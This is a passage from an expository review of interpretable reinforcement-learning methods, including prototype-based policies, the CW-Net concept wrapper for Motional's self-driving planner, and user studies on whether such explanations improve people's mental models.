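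The agent learned by trial and error, using a policy made of readable rules of the form "if the state is close to this prototype, take this action." Each prototype had to be a state the agent had encountered. Training alternated between two steps. Gradient descent adjusted each prototype's action and weight to increase the reward. The program then tried replacing little-used prototypes with recorded states far from the existing ones. The selection favored sets in which a typical state was close to only one prototype.

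The policy blends the prototypes' actions according to closeness, along with a default action of doing nothing. If *w*ᵢ is the weighted closeness to prototype *i*, that prototype's share of the decision is *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ + 1), where the 1 is the default action's weight. When the weighted closeness values add up to 9, the prototypes account for 90% of the action. When they add up to 0.01, in a state unlike any prototype, the prototypes account for about 1%. An operator can therefore see when the agent is in an unfamiliar state, which showing only PW-Net's winning picture would hide.

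With ten prototypes, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using a state described by 28 numbers. Its policy had 378 adjustable parameters, compared with 6,544 in the neural network policy. With the largest number of prototypes tested on each task, the method beat one standard algorithm on five of seven tasks and another on two. Policies with the smallest number were the easiest to inspect, but they lost to both algorithms on all seven tasks. A two-legged walker never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

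Akrour and colleagues then let gradient descent move the prototypes freely. At first, no run produced a successful gait on any of the four walking and running tasks. Unlike a wrapper, an agent that learns from scratch needs varied experience to learn a useful representation of its world, but it also needs a useful representation to explore well. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021) describes this circular dependence. When Akrour and colleagues made the agents explore for longer, the agents found suitable prototypes before learning to move. On every task, at least one of the two gradient-trained versions then earned more reward than the method that restricted prototypes to real states.

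But these more successful prototypes were useless as explanations. Some showed robots with body parts colliding or in unnatural orientations, and the researchers could not relate the prototypes' actions to how the robot moved. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that optimising for reward alone doesn't make prototypes readable.

Requiring prototypes to be real states also had a limitation, because the policy measured closeness directly on the numbers in the state. Two camera images of the same bend can differ in almost every pixel, so images need a more suitable distance, which Akrour and colleagues left to future work to learn. PW-Net's encoder and projections provide such a distance, but a person can no longer check it by hand.

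ProtoSAC, the system in *This State Looks Like That*, also learns its prototypes without an already trained agent. It modifies Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm in which an actor network proposes actions and a critic network estimates how much reward they will bring. The actor is trained to earn a high reward while keeping some randomness in its choices. ProtoSAC replaces the actor with a set of prototypes, each of which represents a cluster of states and has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over actions.

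Suppose one prototype is a left-hand bend with an average steering command of −0.6, and another is a straight road with an average of 0. If the current state has a similarity weight of 0.75 for the bend and 0.25 for the straight, the mixture's average command is −0.45. The agent steers left, but less sharply than it would in a full bend. A user can see from the weights how much each prototype contributed.

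Averaging can produce a bad action when two prototypes call for incompatible ones. A car that could pass an obstacle on either side might give equal weight to a prototype for swerving left and one for swerving right, and the average would steer it straight into the obstacle. An agent that draws its action at random from the mixture would usually swerve one way or the other. PW-Net has the same problem when prototypes with opposite weights cancel out, and it has no distribution to draw from.

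The width of each distribution gives information that a single PW-Net picture lacks. A narrow distribution suggests that the agent does nearly the same thing throughout the cluster. The width is an imperfect guide, though, because the algorithm is designed to encourage randomness.

ProtoSAC earns as much reward as standard Soft Actor-Critic, which is evidence that learning prototypes and a task together need not reduce reward. The built-in encouragement to explore may help, as it did for Akrour and colleagues. The ProtoSAC paper also presents continuous control as an advantage over imitation methods, which it describes as typically limited to discrete actions. That is a weak argument against PW-Net and its successors, which handle continuous steering and braking in Car Racing. The more important difference is that ProtoSAC does not need an already trained agent.

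### Clusters as unnamed categories

In PW-Net, a designer picks a scene and training gathers other situations around it. The automatic methods mostly group situations first and then pick one to represent each group. Shared-PW-Net starts with cluster averages, which are prototypes in the psychological sense, and then replaces them with real scenes, which psychologists would call exemplars. The chosen scene matters less to the decision than the group does, because the agent would behave in nearly the same way if the program had picked a close neighbour instead.

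A group like this already resembles a category, because it covers many situations, including new ones, and the agent responds to them in similar ways. People can sometimes name the group. Akrour and colleagues placed a simulated one-legged hopping robot in each prototype state and ran the attached action for five time steps. They recognised one prototype as landing, another as propelling the body upward and a third as turning the ankle to prepare for the next landing. The robot cycled through these three, and the other prototypes had little effect. *ProtoX* (2022) makes the grouping explicit by dividing an agent's behaviour into scenarios, each with one prototypical state.

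But the researchers chose the names, and the agent's decisions don't depend on them. A landing robot is easy to recognise, but a picture of a left-hand bend on a dark road with a car nearby could represent bends, darkness or traffic. Two users might reasonably infer different categories from it and expect different behaviour in the next situation.

The groups also follow the agent's behaviour, which may not match the distinctions a person would draw. Principal prototype analysis sorts situations by action, so braking for a bend and braking for an obstacle belong to one class with one picture. A scenario type such as "approaching stopped vehicle" would separate them. That label could also be wrong, as it was on the empty road in Motional's test, but an engineer can check it against the road. An unnamed cluster has no label to check, so the engineer can list its members but must decide what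 they are supposed to have in common before looking for odd ones.

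## How a planner decides by scenario type

In CW-Net, engineers name the categories before training. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) explains how the researchers fitted this wrapper to Motional's experimental planner.

### From a scene to a trajectory

The planner receives a symbolic description of the scene from the car's perception software, object by object, and outputs a trajectory for the car to follow. The original planner works in four steps:

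1. A scene encoder *H* turns the description *s* into a list of numbers *h*.
2. A generator *G* proposes trajectories. A hand-written procedure produces 143 smooth ones leading to points along the route. The scene encoder, which already had training in predicting how road users move, adds three more, for a total of 146.
3. A second encoder *E* combines *h* with each trajectory *τ*ᵢ to give a latent vector *z*ᵢ, so one scene produces 146 latent vectors.
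4. A reward layer *R* turns each latent vector into a number that estimates how closely the trajectory resembles human driving. The car follows the trajectory with the highest number.

Motional trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces *R* with two small networks. The first is a concept classifier *C*, which turns each latent vector into scores for named concepts, eight in one version and ten in another. The second is a new reward layer *R*′, which receives only those scores:

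*r*ᵢ = *R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, *τ*ᵢ)))

The car again follows the trajectory with the highest reward, and the dashboard shows that trajectory's concept scores as percentages.

CW-Net scores scenario types separately for each trajectory, rather than once for the whole scene. If all 146 trajectories had the same scores, *R*′ would give them the same reward and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. The percentage beside "intersection" is therefore the score for one possible way of driving through the scene.

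*R*′ also differs from the last step of PW-Net, which multiplies each similarity by a fixed weight, so a user can work out how much each prototype added to an action. *R*′ is a small multi-layer network, so the effect of one score can depend on the others. CW-Net users therefore see the scores that went into a decision but not how the network combined them.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a planner has only two trajectories, "keep going" and "stop", and three concepts: "approaching stopped vehicle" (*A*), "intersection" (*I*) and "stopped" (*S*). Suppose also that training has produced this simple reward layer:

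*r* = 1 − *S* + 2*AS* − 0.2*I*

The planner generally prefers to keep moving, but it earns extra reward for stopping when a stopped vehicle seems to be ahead. All the numbers are invented.

| Scene | Trajectory | *A* | *I* | *S* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Keep going | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.86** |
| Clear road | Stop | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Apparent stopped vehicle | Keep going | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
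| Apparent stopped vehicle | Stop | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | **1.48** |

Only *A* differs between the two scenes. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.8 makes the planner choose to stop, with the switch at 0.5. The calculation is the same whether or not a vehicle is there, so a mistaken score of 0.8 on an empty road would also stop the car.

"Intersection" lowers both rewards by 0.06, so it can't affect the choice in this example. But the dashboard would show it at 30%, and an operator might reasonably take it for part of the reason. To rule it out, the operator would need to know the reward formula or see what happened when the score changed.

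### Training on labels and on the planner's own choices

Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net on two datasets. The first had 500,000 recorded situations and eight concepts: turning left, turning right, going straight, stopped, slow, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, and within three metres of another vehicle. The second had 3 million situations and ten concepts: slow, stopped, fast, near a stop sign, near a traffic light, near a pedestrian, near a cyclist, at an intersection, following another vehicle, and in a passenger pickup and drop-off zone.

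Several of these concepts describe the car's own motion. A high score for "slow" when the car is moving slowly restates what the car is doing but gives little reason for it. "Approaching stopped vehicle" is a more useful explanation because it refers to something outside the car that the operator can look for.

During training, the encoders and the trajectory generator stay frozen while the training program adjusts *C* and *R*′ to reduce the average of two losses:

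*L* = ½ (*L*concept + *L*trajectory)

The concept loss compares the scores with the labels. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct answer. If a stopped vehicle is ahead, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61. In the first dataset, the researchers treated steering as a single choice between left, right and straight, and speed as a choice between slow and stopped. In the second, they treated every concept as a separate yes-or-no question.

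The trajectory loss compares CW-Net's choice with the original planner's. In the worked example, the usual way of converting rewards into probabilities would give stopping a 62% chance when *A* is 0.8. If the original planner also stopped, the trajectory loss would be 0.48, and minimizing that loss would widen the gap between the two rewards. To keep common situations from dominating training, the researchers also used a focal loss, which reduces the penalty on examples that the network already handles well.

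The two losses can conflict. Suppose the original planner brakes for no good reason on an empty road. The "approaching stopped vehicle" score should be low to match the labels, but CW-Net can copy the braking only if its scores combine to rank stopping highest. Averaging the losses would normally let the trajectory loss adjust the classifier as well as the reward layer. If it does, training may produce a score that is too high for the label but helps CW-Net imitate the planner.

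The published version used different training data. MIT News reports 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The preprint's datasets contain far fewer than 130 million situations, but each situation came with 141 additional trajectories, so the researchers also describe the datasets as 70.5 million and 423 million examples. If the 130 million also counts trajectories, it corresponds to about 920,000 situations, which is between the sizes of the preprint's two datasets.

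### A classifier beside the planner

Kenny and colleagues also built a version in which the planner still decides using the original reward layer. The concept classifier receives the same latent vectors and displays its scores, but the planner doesn't use these scores, so the car drives exactly as it did before. This version is also simpler to add.

The parallel version loses the guarantee that the planner computed its decision from the displayed scores. A latent vector may contain enough information to recognise an intersection even if the reward layer does not use that information. The classifier would then correctly display "intersection" while the car braked for some other reason. In the main version, an engineer could set the "intersection" score to zero and see whether the car's choice changed, but this test would not work in the parallel version because the displayed scores do not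 affect the choice.

The researchers acknowledge that the parallel version may be less faithful, but argue that explanations of this kind are often accurate, citing two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP. These methods support the argument indirectly, because they estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, whereas the parallel classifier only detects whether information is present. One of the preprint's three road-test episodes, in which the car stopped beside parked vehicles, used the parallel version, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

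### How well the wrapped planner drives

The researchers compared CW-Net with the original planner on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded driving. The simulations were closed-loop, meaning each decision changed the situation the car faced next, so a small difference in steering could build up. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for CW-Net and the second for the original planner.

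| Situation | Progress relative to the human driver | Runs without an at-fault collision | Distance from the human trajectory at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane (968 scenarios) | 94.0% / 93.9% | 90.9% / 90.9% | 0.78 m / 0.78 m |
| Slowing from high speed (1,099) | 99.0% / 99.0% | 94.5% / 94.3% | 0.93 m / 0.93 m |
| Starting from a stop (919) | 74.1% / 73.6% | 80.7% / 80.3% | 1.24 m / 1.25 m |

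Wrapping this planner in CW-Net did not make it drive worse. Kenny and colleagues report that the wrapped and unwrapped versions differ by less than 1% on every measure, but two of their measures differ by 1.1% and 1.3%. Both are measures of distance from the human trajectory when starting from a stop, and CW-Net is closer to that trajectory on both.

The planner had obvious weaknesses and caused collisions in about a fifth of the starts from a stop. The researchers wanted a planner that sometimes behaved unexpectedly so they would have something to explain.

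The preprint also lists a "ranker accuracy" of 94% with eight concepts and 95% with ten. This appears to be the share of test cases in which CW-Net picked the same trajectory as the original planner. If so, the two differed in about 5 to 6% of cases, though many of the 146 trajectories are probably so similar that choosing one over another wouldn't matter on the road.

### How well it recognises the scenario types

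The classifier was much worse at matching the labels than CW-Net was at copying the driving. The preprint reports an average accuracy of 54%, precision of 23%, recall of 77% and F1 score of 0.31 on the 5% of data held out for testing.

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive reports that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. For "approaching stopped vehicle", precision was 20% and recall was 89%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test cases carry this label. The classifier would find 89 of them, but it would also report a stopped vehicle in 356 cases without one. On these figures, false alarms like the one beside the traffic cone were common.

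The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a way that punishes a low value in either:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If only 3% of scenes contained a pedestrian, a classifier that reported one in every scene would have perfect recall but only 3% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be a misleading 52%, while the F1 score would be 6%.

| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
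| Slow | 73% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Fast | 49% | 86% | 0.63 |
| Pickup and drop-off zone | 30% | 86% | 0.44 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% | 0.33 |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% | 0.17 |
| Close to a pedestrian | 3% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Close to a stop sign | 3% | 84% | 0.05 |
| Following another vehicle | 2% | 84% | 0.04 |
| Close to a cyclist | 0% | 42% | 0.00 |

For all 13 concepts with a precision and a recall in the preprint, the listed accuracy equals the average of the two, allowing for rounding. For "approaching stopped vehicle", the average of 20% and 89% is 54.5%, and the listed accuracy is 55%. The overall accuracy of 54% therefore isn't the share of all answers that are correct, which is what accuracy normally means, so precision and recall are safer to rely on.

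The two best results are for the car's own speed, and some of the worst are for pedestrians, cyclists and stop signs, where an operator most needs a warning. Precision may be low partly because true cases are rare, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are true cases. An operator who paid attention only to very high percentages would probably see fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

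As a further check, the researchers compared scores from a car park and an open test track. As expected, the scores for left and right turns were generally higher in the car park, and those for going straight were higher on the track. The scores in both places were strongly biased towards "close to another vehicle" and "stopped".

Kenny and colleagues defend these results in two ways. They expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more clearly, so that a classifier can recognise them. They also argue that a failure to recognise something is informative, because knowing that a car can't distinguish red lights from green ones explains why it might fail to stop. The cyclist results partly support the second point. In the road tests, the cyclist score stayed below 1%, and a later analysis found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists.

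However, the classifier is a new component and can introduce its own errors. It might fail to extract good information about pedestrians that a latent vector contains. A bad score would then accurately reflect what the wrapped planner used but misrepresent what the original planner had learned. MIT News says the larger dataset let CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but it gives no precision or recall for the published version.

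### Choosing enough concepts

CW-Net is a form of concept bottleneck, a design in which a network predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) traces the design to 2020 work on supervised learning by Koh and colleagues. Researchers have since adapted it to agents. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), for example, uses several concept layers in a row and includes relations between objects. In *Pong*, such a relation might be whether the ball is above the paddle.

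A bottleneck can only work well if its concepts distinguish the situations that call for different actions. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a way of choosing concepts automatically. They start with a pool of yes-or-no concepts and an agent that already performs the task. For every pair of situations, they calculate how much the long-term value of the same action can differ. Two situations with the same concept values look identical to the new policy, so the largest such difference among them, *ε*, measures the worst confusion that the concepts allow. The resulting loss in long-term reward is at most

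2*ε* / (1 − *γ*)²

Here *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step relative to the one before. The bound is 200 times *ε* when *γ* is 0.9 and 20,000 times *ε* when *γ* is 0.99. It therefore guarantees little unless the confusion is tiny, and the experiments are more informative.

Raman and colleagues let each policy use a quarter of the available concepts. When the concept values were exact, their method for selecting concepts earned 159% more reward than the best alternative in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It earned 44% more in a simulation of insulin dosing and 28% more in MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key and open a door. The gain in *Boxing* was only 5%, and the method did poorly in *Pong*.

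They also varied the number and accuracy of the concepts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the CartPole policy scored at most 38 with two concepts, however accurate they were, and at most 43 with concept predictors that were right 85% of the time. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, it scored 77.

CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, which looks surprising beside these results. Its ten concepts include being close to a traffic light but not the light's colour. If each score conveyed only the concept it is named after, a red light and a green one could produce identical scores, and the planner couldn't learn to stop for one and drive through the other. The labels for pedestrians and cyclists were also very unreliable.

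This is likely because its scores are graded. "Traffic light" scores of 0.71 and 0.78 can lead to different rewards, even though an operator would read both as "probably near a traffic light". Ten graded scores can therefore carry far more information than ten yes-or-no answers, including leakage that helps the planner drive.

A concept layer also lets a person correct a mistaken concept while the agent is running. When Raman and colleagues corrected half the concepts, agents with automatically selected concepts again earned the most reward. Their lead over the alternatives was 87% in MiniGrid and 40% in CartPole but at most 4% in *Pong* and *Boxing*. An operator of CW-Net could in principle lower a false "approaching stopped vehicle" score in the same way. But if the scores carry extra information, the correction could remove other information the planner needs.

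### Cheaper labels, or none

Labels are easy to obtain in CartPole because the simulator already contains every object's position and speed. Road scenes need a person or a model to label them, and each new concept adds work. Peng (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, used vision models to find and outline objects in each frame, then combined their outputs into concept labels. An engineer can therefore change the concepts without relabelling the recordings by hand. Peng reports that a driving model with this concept layer was at least as accurate as the original.

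Pravetz's *Prism* uses no labels. It sorts an agent's latent vectors into 64 clusters, and a new policy receives only the number of the current cluster. On a 7×7 Go board, the policy won 99.1% of its games against a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent. Replacing the cluster number with another changed the agent's move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, which is good evidence that the policy uses the clusters.

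The win rate is weaker evidence that the clusters preserve the agent's strategy, because in another of Pravetz's tests, a policy that always made the same choice won 97.2% of its games against the same opponent. On the video game *Breakout*, the method did no better than a random agent. Pravetz concludes that the method suits only tasks that divide naturally into distinct situations. Driving may be a poor candidate, since distance and speed vary continuously.

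*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled concepts to help teams of agents coordinate, but the closest comparison with CW-Net is a driving system. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder immediately before the part of a planner that scores trajectories. The autoencoder represents each latent vector as a combination of features, then reconstructs the vector from them. The version they chose had 256 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They interpreted features afterwards by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly. Several features responded to a car ahead, with different sensitivities to its distance, type and colour.

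The planner's driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496 with the autoencoder in place, although the reconstruction preserved more than 99% of the variation in the latent vectors. CW-Net compressed its latent vectors much further, to eight or ten scores, without a comparable loss. This may be because CW-Net learned to copy its planner's choices, while the autoencoder learned to reproduce latent vectors. But the two systems used different planners and benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

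Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features, and the driving score rose to 0.593. The car stayed within the drivable area more often and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. They had chosen the features for their effects on the trajectory scores, without identifying what any of them represented. An engineer can therefore improve a planner by changing its internal features without knowing what they represent.

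Their analysis also found that one of the "car ahead" features affected the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. A close vehicle in front often means the car is near a junction, and the planner had learned to use this correlation. CW-Net's reward layer could learn the same kind of shortcut, and a correctly named concept would then influence the car for a reason its name doesn't suggest.

Motzkus and Bernhard also tested features restricted to mixtures of real examples, which makes them resemble prototypes. With 1,024 features, 128 of them active at once, these features gave a driving score of 0.151, compared with 0.552 for unrestricted features. They suspect that the restricted features memorised particular recordings, because the dataset contains many similar frames from the same scenes. This fits Kenny and colleagues' view that general types are more robust than particular cases.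 But the restricted features also reconstructed the latent vectors less accurately, which alone could have lowered the driving score.

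## What people learned from the explanations

A wrapper can copy an agent's driving almost perfectly and still be a poor explanation if people misunderstand what it displays. Researchers therefore test people's mental models, which are their ideas of why a system acts as it does and what it will do next. They tested PW-Net by asking people to predict when a racing car would fail, and CW-Net mainly by checking whether people understood why a real car had stopped.

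### Prototypes and the racing car

Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net gave people better-calibrated trust and better task performance than black-box agents or standard methods of explaining an agent did. Trust is well calibrated when a person trusts the agent in situations it can handle and distrusts it in situations it can't. Including other explanations made the test more demanding than a comparison with a black box alone, because any explanation gives people something to study and may make them think harder.

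In the Car Racing study in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang tested whether prototypes chosen by an algorithm would also help people. They recruited two groups of 25 participants. One group saw pictures of the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned over millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available.

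Everyone then looked at the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The agent drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in all ten from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles.

In the ordinary scenes, the two groups gave similar ratings. In the altered scenes, the group without an explanation tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the people who had seen prototypes gave lower, more accurate ratings. Prototypes did not raise people's overall confidence. Vamshi and Yang present these results in words and plots, without a significance test. With 25 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences (about 0.8 standard deviations), so it may have missed a smaller effect of the prototypes in the ordinary scenes.

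It is also unclear what participants learned about this particular agent. Since the car failed in every altered scene and in no ordinary one, a participant could get every answer right by rating anything unfamiliar as unsafe. Prototypes may encourage this strategy, because a red obstacle stands out beside pictures of a normal track. The strategy would serve a safety operator quite well, but it would also make the operator distrust the car in new situations it can handle. Altered scenes in which the agent drove safely would have shown whether participants understood the agent or were just using this strategy.

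Participants saw the same prototypes for every scene, as a global explanation of the agent in general. Showing PW-Net's similarity scores for each scene might have helped more in the altered scenes, where low scores for every prototype would have been a direct warning. But the scores might also have misled people if the network had scored a road with a red obstacle as similar to the prototype for accelerating.

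Vamshi and Yang also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each prototype represented its action. Participants rated pictures chosen by people and by the algorithm about equally for accelerating, but slightly preferred those chosen by people for braking and for steering left and right. These small differences support the use of automatic selection in a game like this one. However, a picture of a left-hand bend can illustrate steering left very well without giving a viewer much help in predicting when the agent will leave the road.

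### Three unexpected stops

Some evidence for scenario types comes from CW-Net's explanations of a real car's behaviour. Motional drove a robotaxi on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel, and MIT News reports that the explanations helped the driver predict what the car would do in surprising situations. The CW-Net preprint describes three episodes, and the car stopped in each.

In one episode, the car stopped beside parked vehicles. The researchers were using the version of CW-Net that runs alongside the planner, so the displayed scores had no effect on the car. A high score for "close to another vehicle" would be weak evidence of why the car stopped, especially since that score also tended to be high on an open test track. The episode shows how a driver might use a concept display, but not that a causally faithful explanation corrected a driver's belief.

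The traffic cone episode provides better evidence because the researchers removed the cone to see whether the car would still stop. The driver thought the car had stopped for the cone, while CW-Net's display showed a stopped vehicle that was not there. If the driver was right, the car should have driven on without the cone. Instead it stopped again, which is consistent with the planner reacting to a vehicle it had wrongly registered.

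Removing the cone would have shown that the driver's explanation was wrong even without a display. CW-Net contributed another possible explanation, which helped the driver predict what the car would do on the next approach and gave the engineers a fault to look for. This explanation is plausible, but the classifier raised so many false alarms about stopped vehicles that some would coincide with stops they did not cause. The evidence would be stronger if the classifier's score was unusually high at that spot, or if the car drove on when an engineer set the score to zero.

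The cyclist episode matters most for safety. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. According to MIT News, the planner was not properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The car stopped only because a separate emergency braking procedure took over when the car got too close.

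The driver had seen the car behave correctly every time and had drawn the wrong conclusion. This mistake could be dangerous, because a driver who thinks the planner has detected the cyclist has no reason to slow down or take over early, as they could if they knew that only the emergency brake was working. Watching more of the same successful stops would probably have strengthened the false belief, so the driver can learn something from an explanation that they can't learn from watching the car.

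CW-Net's evidence in this episode was a cyclist score below 1%. That score alone was ambiguous, because the classifier often missed cyclists and the planner might have registered this one even though the classifier didn't. The researchers later found that the planner's inputs had no suitable features for cyclists, which made this unlikely, and the planned path also suggested that the planner had missed the cyclist. An engineer might have found the problem from the path and the emergency braking record, without any concept scores, but probably not while sitting in the car.

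### Asking 120 people about the driver's belief

A few episodes on a test track can't show how often such explanations help, and a safety driver knows more about these cars than most people do. For these reasons, the preprint includes an online study with 120 people. The study used a seven-point scale to measure how far people agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

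This is a very large difference for a study of this kind. The reported effect size (Cohen's *d*) is 1.58, so the gap between the group averages was 1.58 times the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers followed a bell curve, then about 87% of the time a randomly chosen person without the explanations would agree with the mistaken belief more strongly than one with them.

On average, people without explanations clearly leaned towards the mistaken belief, while people with them were only slightly on the disagreement side of the scale's midpoint of 4. The gap of 2.09 points and the effect size imply a spread of about 1.3 points. On the same bell-curve assumption, nearly a third of the people who had the explanations would still have been above the midpoint. Many people therefore seem to have become doubtful about the driver's belief without firmly rejecting it.

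Rejecting a false belief is also easier than forming a correct one. Suppose a participant reads the label "approaching stopped vehicle" and then has to say whether a cone made the car stop. The label gives a different cause, so the participant can reject the cone theory just by believing the label. An incorrect label, such as "close to a pedestrian", might lower agreement with the cone theory too. A third group given plausible but false labels would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanation being right.

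The measure also doesn't test whether people can predict the car's next decision. A person might learn that the cone was irrelevant and still not know whether the car would stop 50 metres further on. The work published in *Nature* in 2026 came closer to testing this. MIT News reports that in larger online simulation studies, which used real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do, but it gives no figures. Prediction is a better test than agreement because people's answers can be checked against what the car actually did.

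### How the comparison affects the result

The size of an explanation's effect depends on what the comparison group sees. In the 2026 racing study, the control group read a sentence about how the car had been trained, which didn't help them with any particular scene. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested the effect of such uninformative text. About 190 people worked with an agent and received no explanation, a "placebic" explanation (one that looks like an explanation but has no useful information) or an actionable explanation that they could use in the task. The table shows their average error per selection.

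| Explanation | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable explanation reduced errors by 12% compared with no explanation and by 17% compared with a placebic explanation, which was filler text. The placebic group had already made slightly more errors in practice, so the difference between the two controls may be chance. The difference is still a reason to include a group that gets no explanation, since comparing only with filler could make a real explanation look better than it is.

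People given placebic explanations were about as satisfied with the agent as those given actionable ones, and the two groups' ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly. Asking people whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it is informative. The racing study and the CW-Net studies avoided this problem by measuring people's judgments about the car.

Studies that give every group a real explanation provide stronger evidence for a particular kind of explanation than studies that compare it with no explanation. In one such study, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained extra models alongside the agent to estimate how strongly each source of reward or penalty influenced it in each situation. If a user asked why a robot had gone down instead of up, the system could answer that the upward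 route passed close to some stairs. People who received these explanations guessed the agent's actions better than people who received other standard types of explanation.

People's existing knowledge also affects these comparisons. Almost everyone has ideas about what a car should do at a bend or near a cyclist. In the ordinary racing scenes, common sense was probably enough to predict that the car would be safe, which may be why prototypes made no difference there. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, disguised the task so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One simulated robot had to deliver a package while avoiding mud and visiting recharge stations, but participants saw the mud as yellow squares and the stations as green hexagons. They could learn what the shapes meant only from examples of the robot's behaviour.

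Narayan then asked the participants to predict the robot's path in new layouts. Correcting wrong examples and explaining their reasoning aloud helped people remember the policy over time. The participants who made the best predictions used the examples to work out which rewards and penalties the robot was responding to.

Prediction tests also show how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received explanations of an AI's decisions that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. They made 20 practice predictions with feedback after each one, then 20 without. Only participants with fully correct explanations predicted the AI's decisions better than chance; even the 85% group never clearly did. Those with fully correct explanations were ahead of the other groups within the first several practice predictions.

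This result is a greater concern for the version of CW-Net that runs beside the planner than for the main version. In the main version, even a false score affects what the car does, so it can help a person predict a stop. In the parallel version, the scores may not match the car's decision. If people need nearly perfect explanations before they can use them, even occasional mismatches could make the display useless for prediction. But a driver may be less sensitive to mismatches than those participants, because a driver can also see the road.

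### Comparing examples with general categories

The PW-Net and CW-Net studies can't show whether prototypes or scenario types explain better, because one used a racing game and the other a real self-driving car, with different questions and comparison groups. Research on other AI systems comes closer to a direct comparison, although most of it is about classifiers that give advice to people.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested examples and general rules on the same task. They divided 288 people into six groups and asked them to accept or reject loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups also received one kind of explanation each:

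- three past applications most similar to the present one, with the AI's prediction for each
- an if-then rule that covered the application, with figures for how reliable and how widely applicable it was
- a chart of how much each detail, such as income, counted for or against the application
- three altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite decision

After eight practice cases, each person decided eight more. The AI was wrong in three of the eight, so a person who always followed it would get 62.5% right.

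The altered applications, called counterfactuals, improved overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand than the other explanations. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people more likely to follow it and made the decision feel easier. The chart of details, which Cau and Spano had expected to work best, did not improve accuracy over the other conditions.

A counterfactual is closer to an example than to a rule, because it is a complete case that a person can inspect. Unlike an ordinary prototype, it also shows where the decision would change. For a racing car, the equivalent would be two nearly identical scenes, with the car braking in one and accelerating in the other. PW-Net's pictures show typical cases of braking and accelerating, so people may learn less from them about the situations in between.

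Cau and Spano suggest combining several kinds of explanation so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another, though each of their participants saw only one kind. They also cite an earlier study by Cau and colleagues on stock trading. In that study, when the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often if they had seen examples than if they had seen rules or the weights of individual details. A convincing past case may make people less likely to question a bad prediction.

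Wider evidence suggests that both kinds of explanation carry this risk. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rules and examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even when those predictions were wrong. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found something similar for named concepts, in a study of skin disease diagnosis with dermatology specialists and a simulated task with 104 lay participants. Concept explanations increased people's agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

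Most tests with expert users come from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Eleven used examples, six used concepts, and 37 used methods such as heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image. Several of the example and concept studies reported that both clinicians' opinions and their performance improved. In one, example-based explanations raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Of the 51 studies, however, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated 31 as having a high risk of bias.

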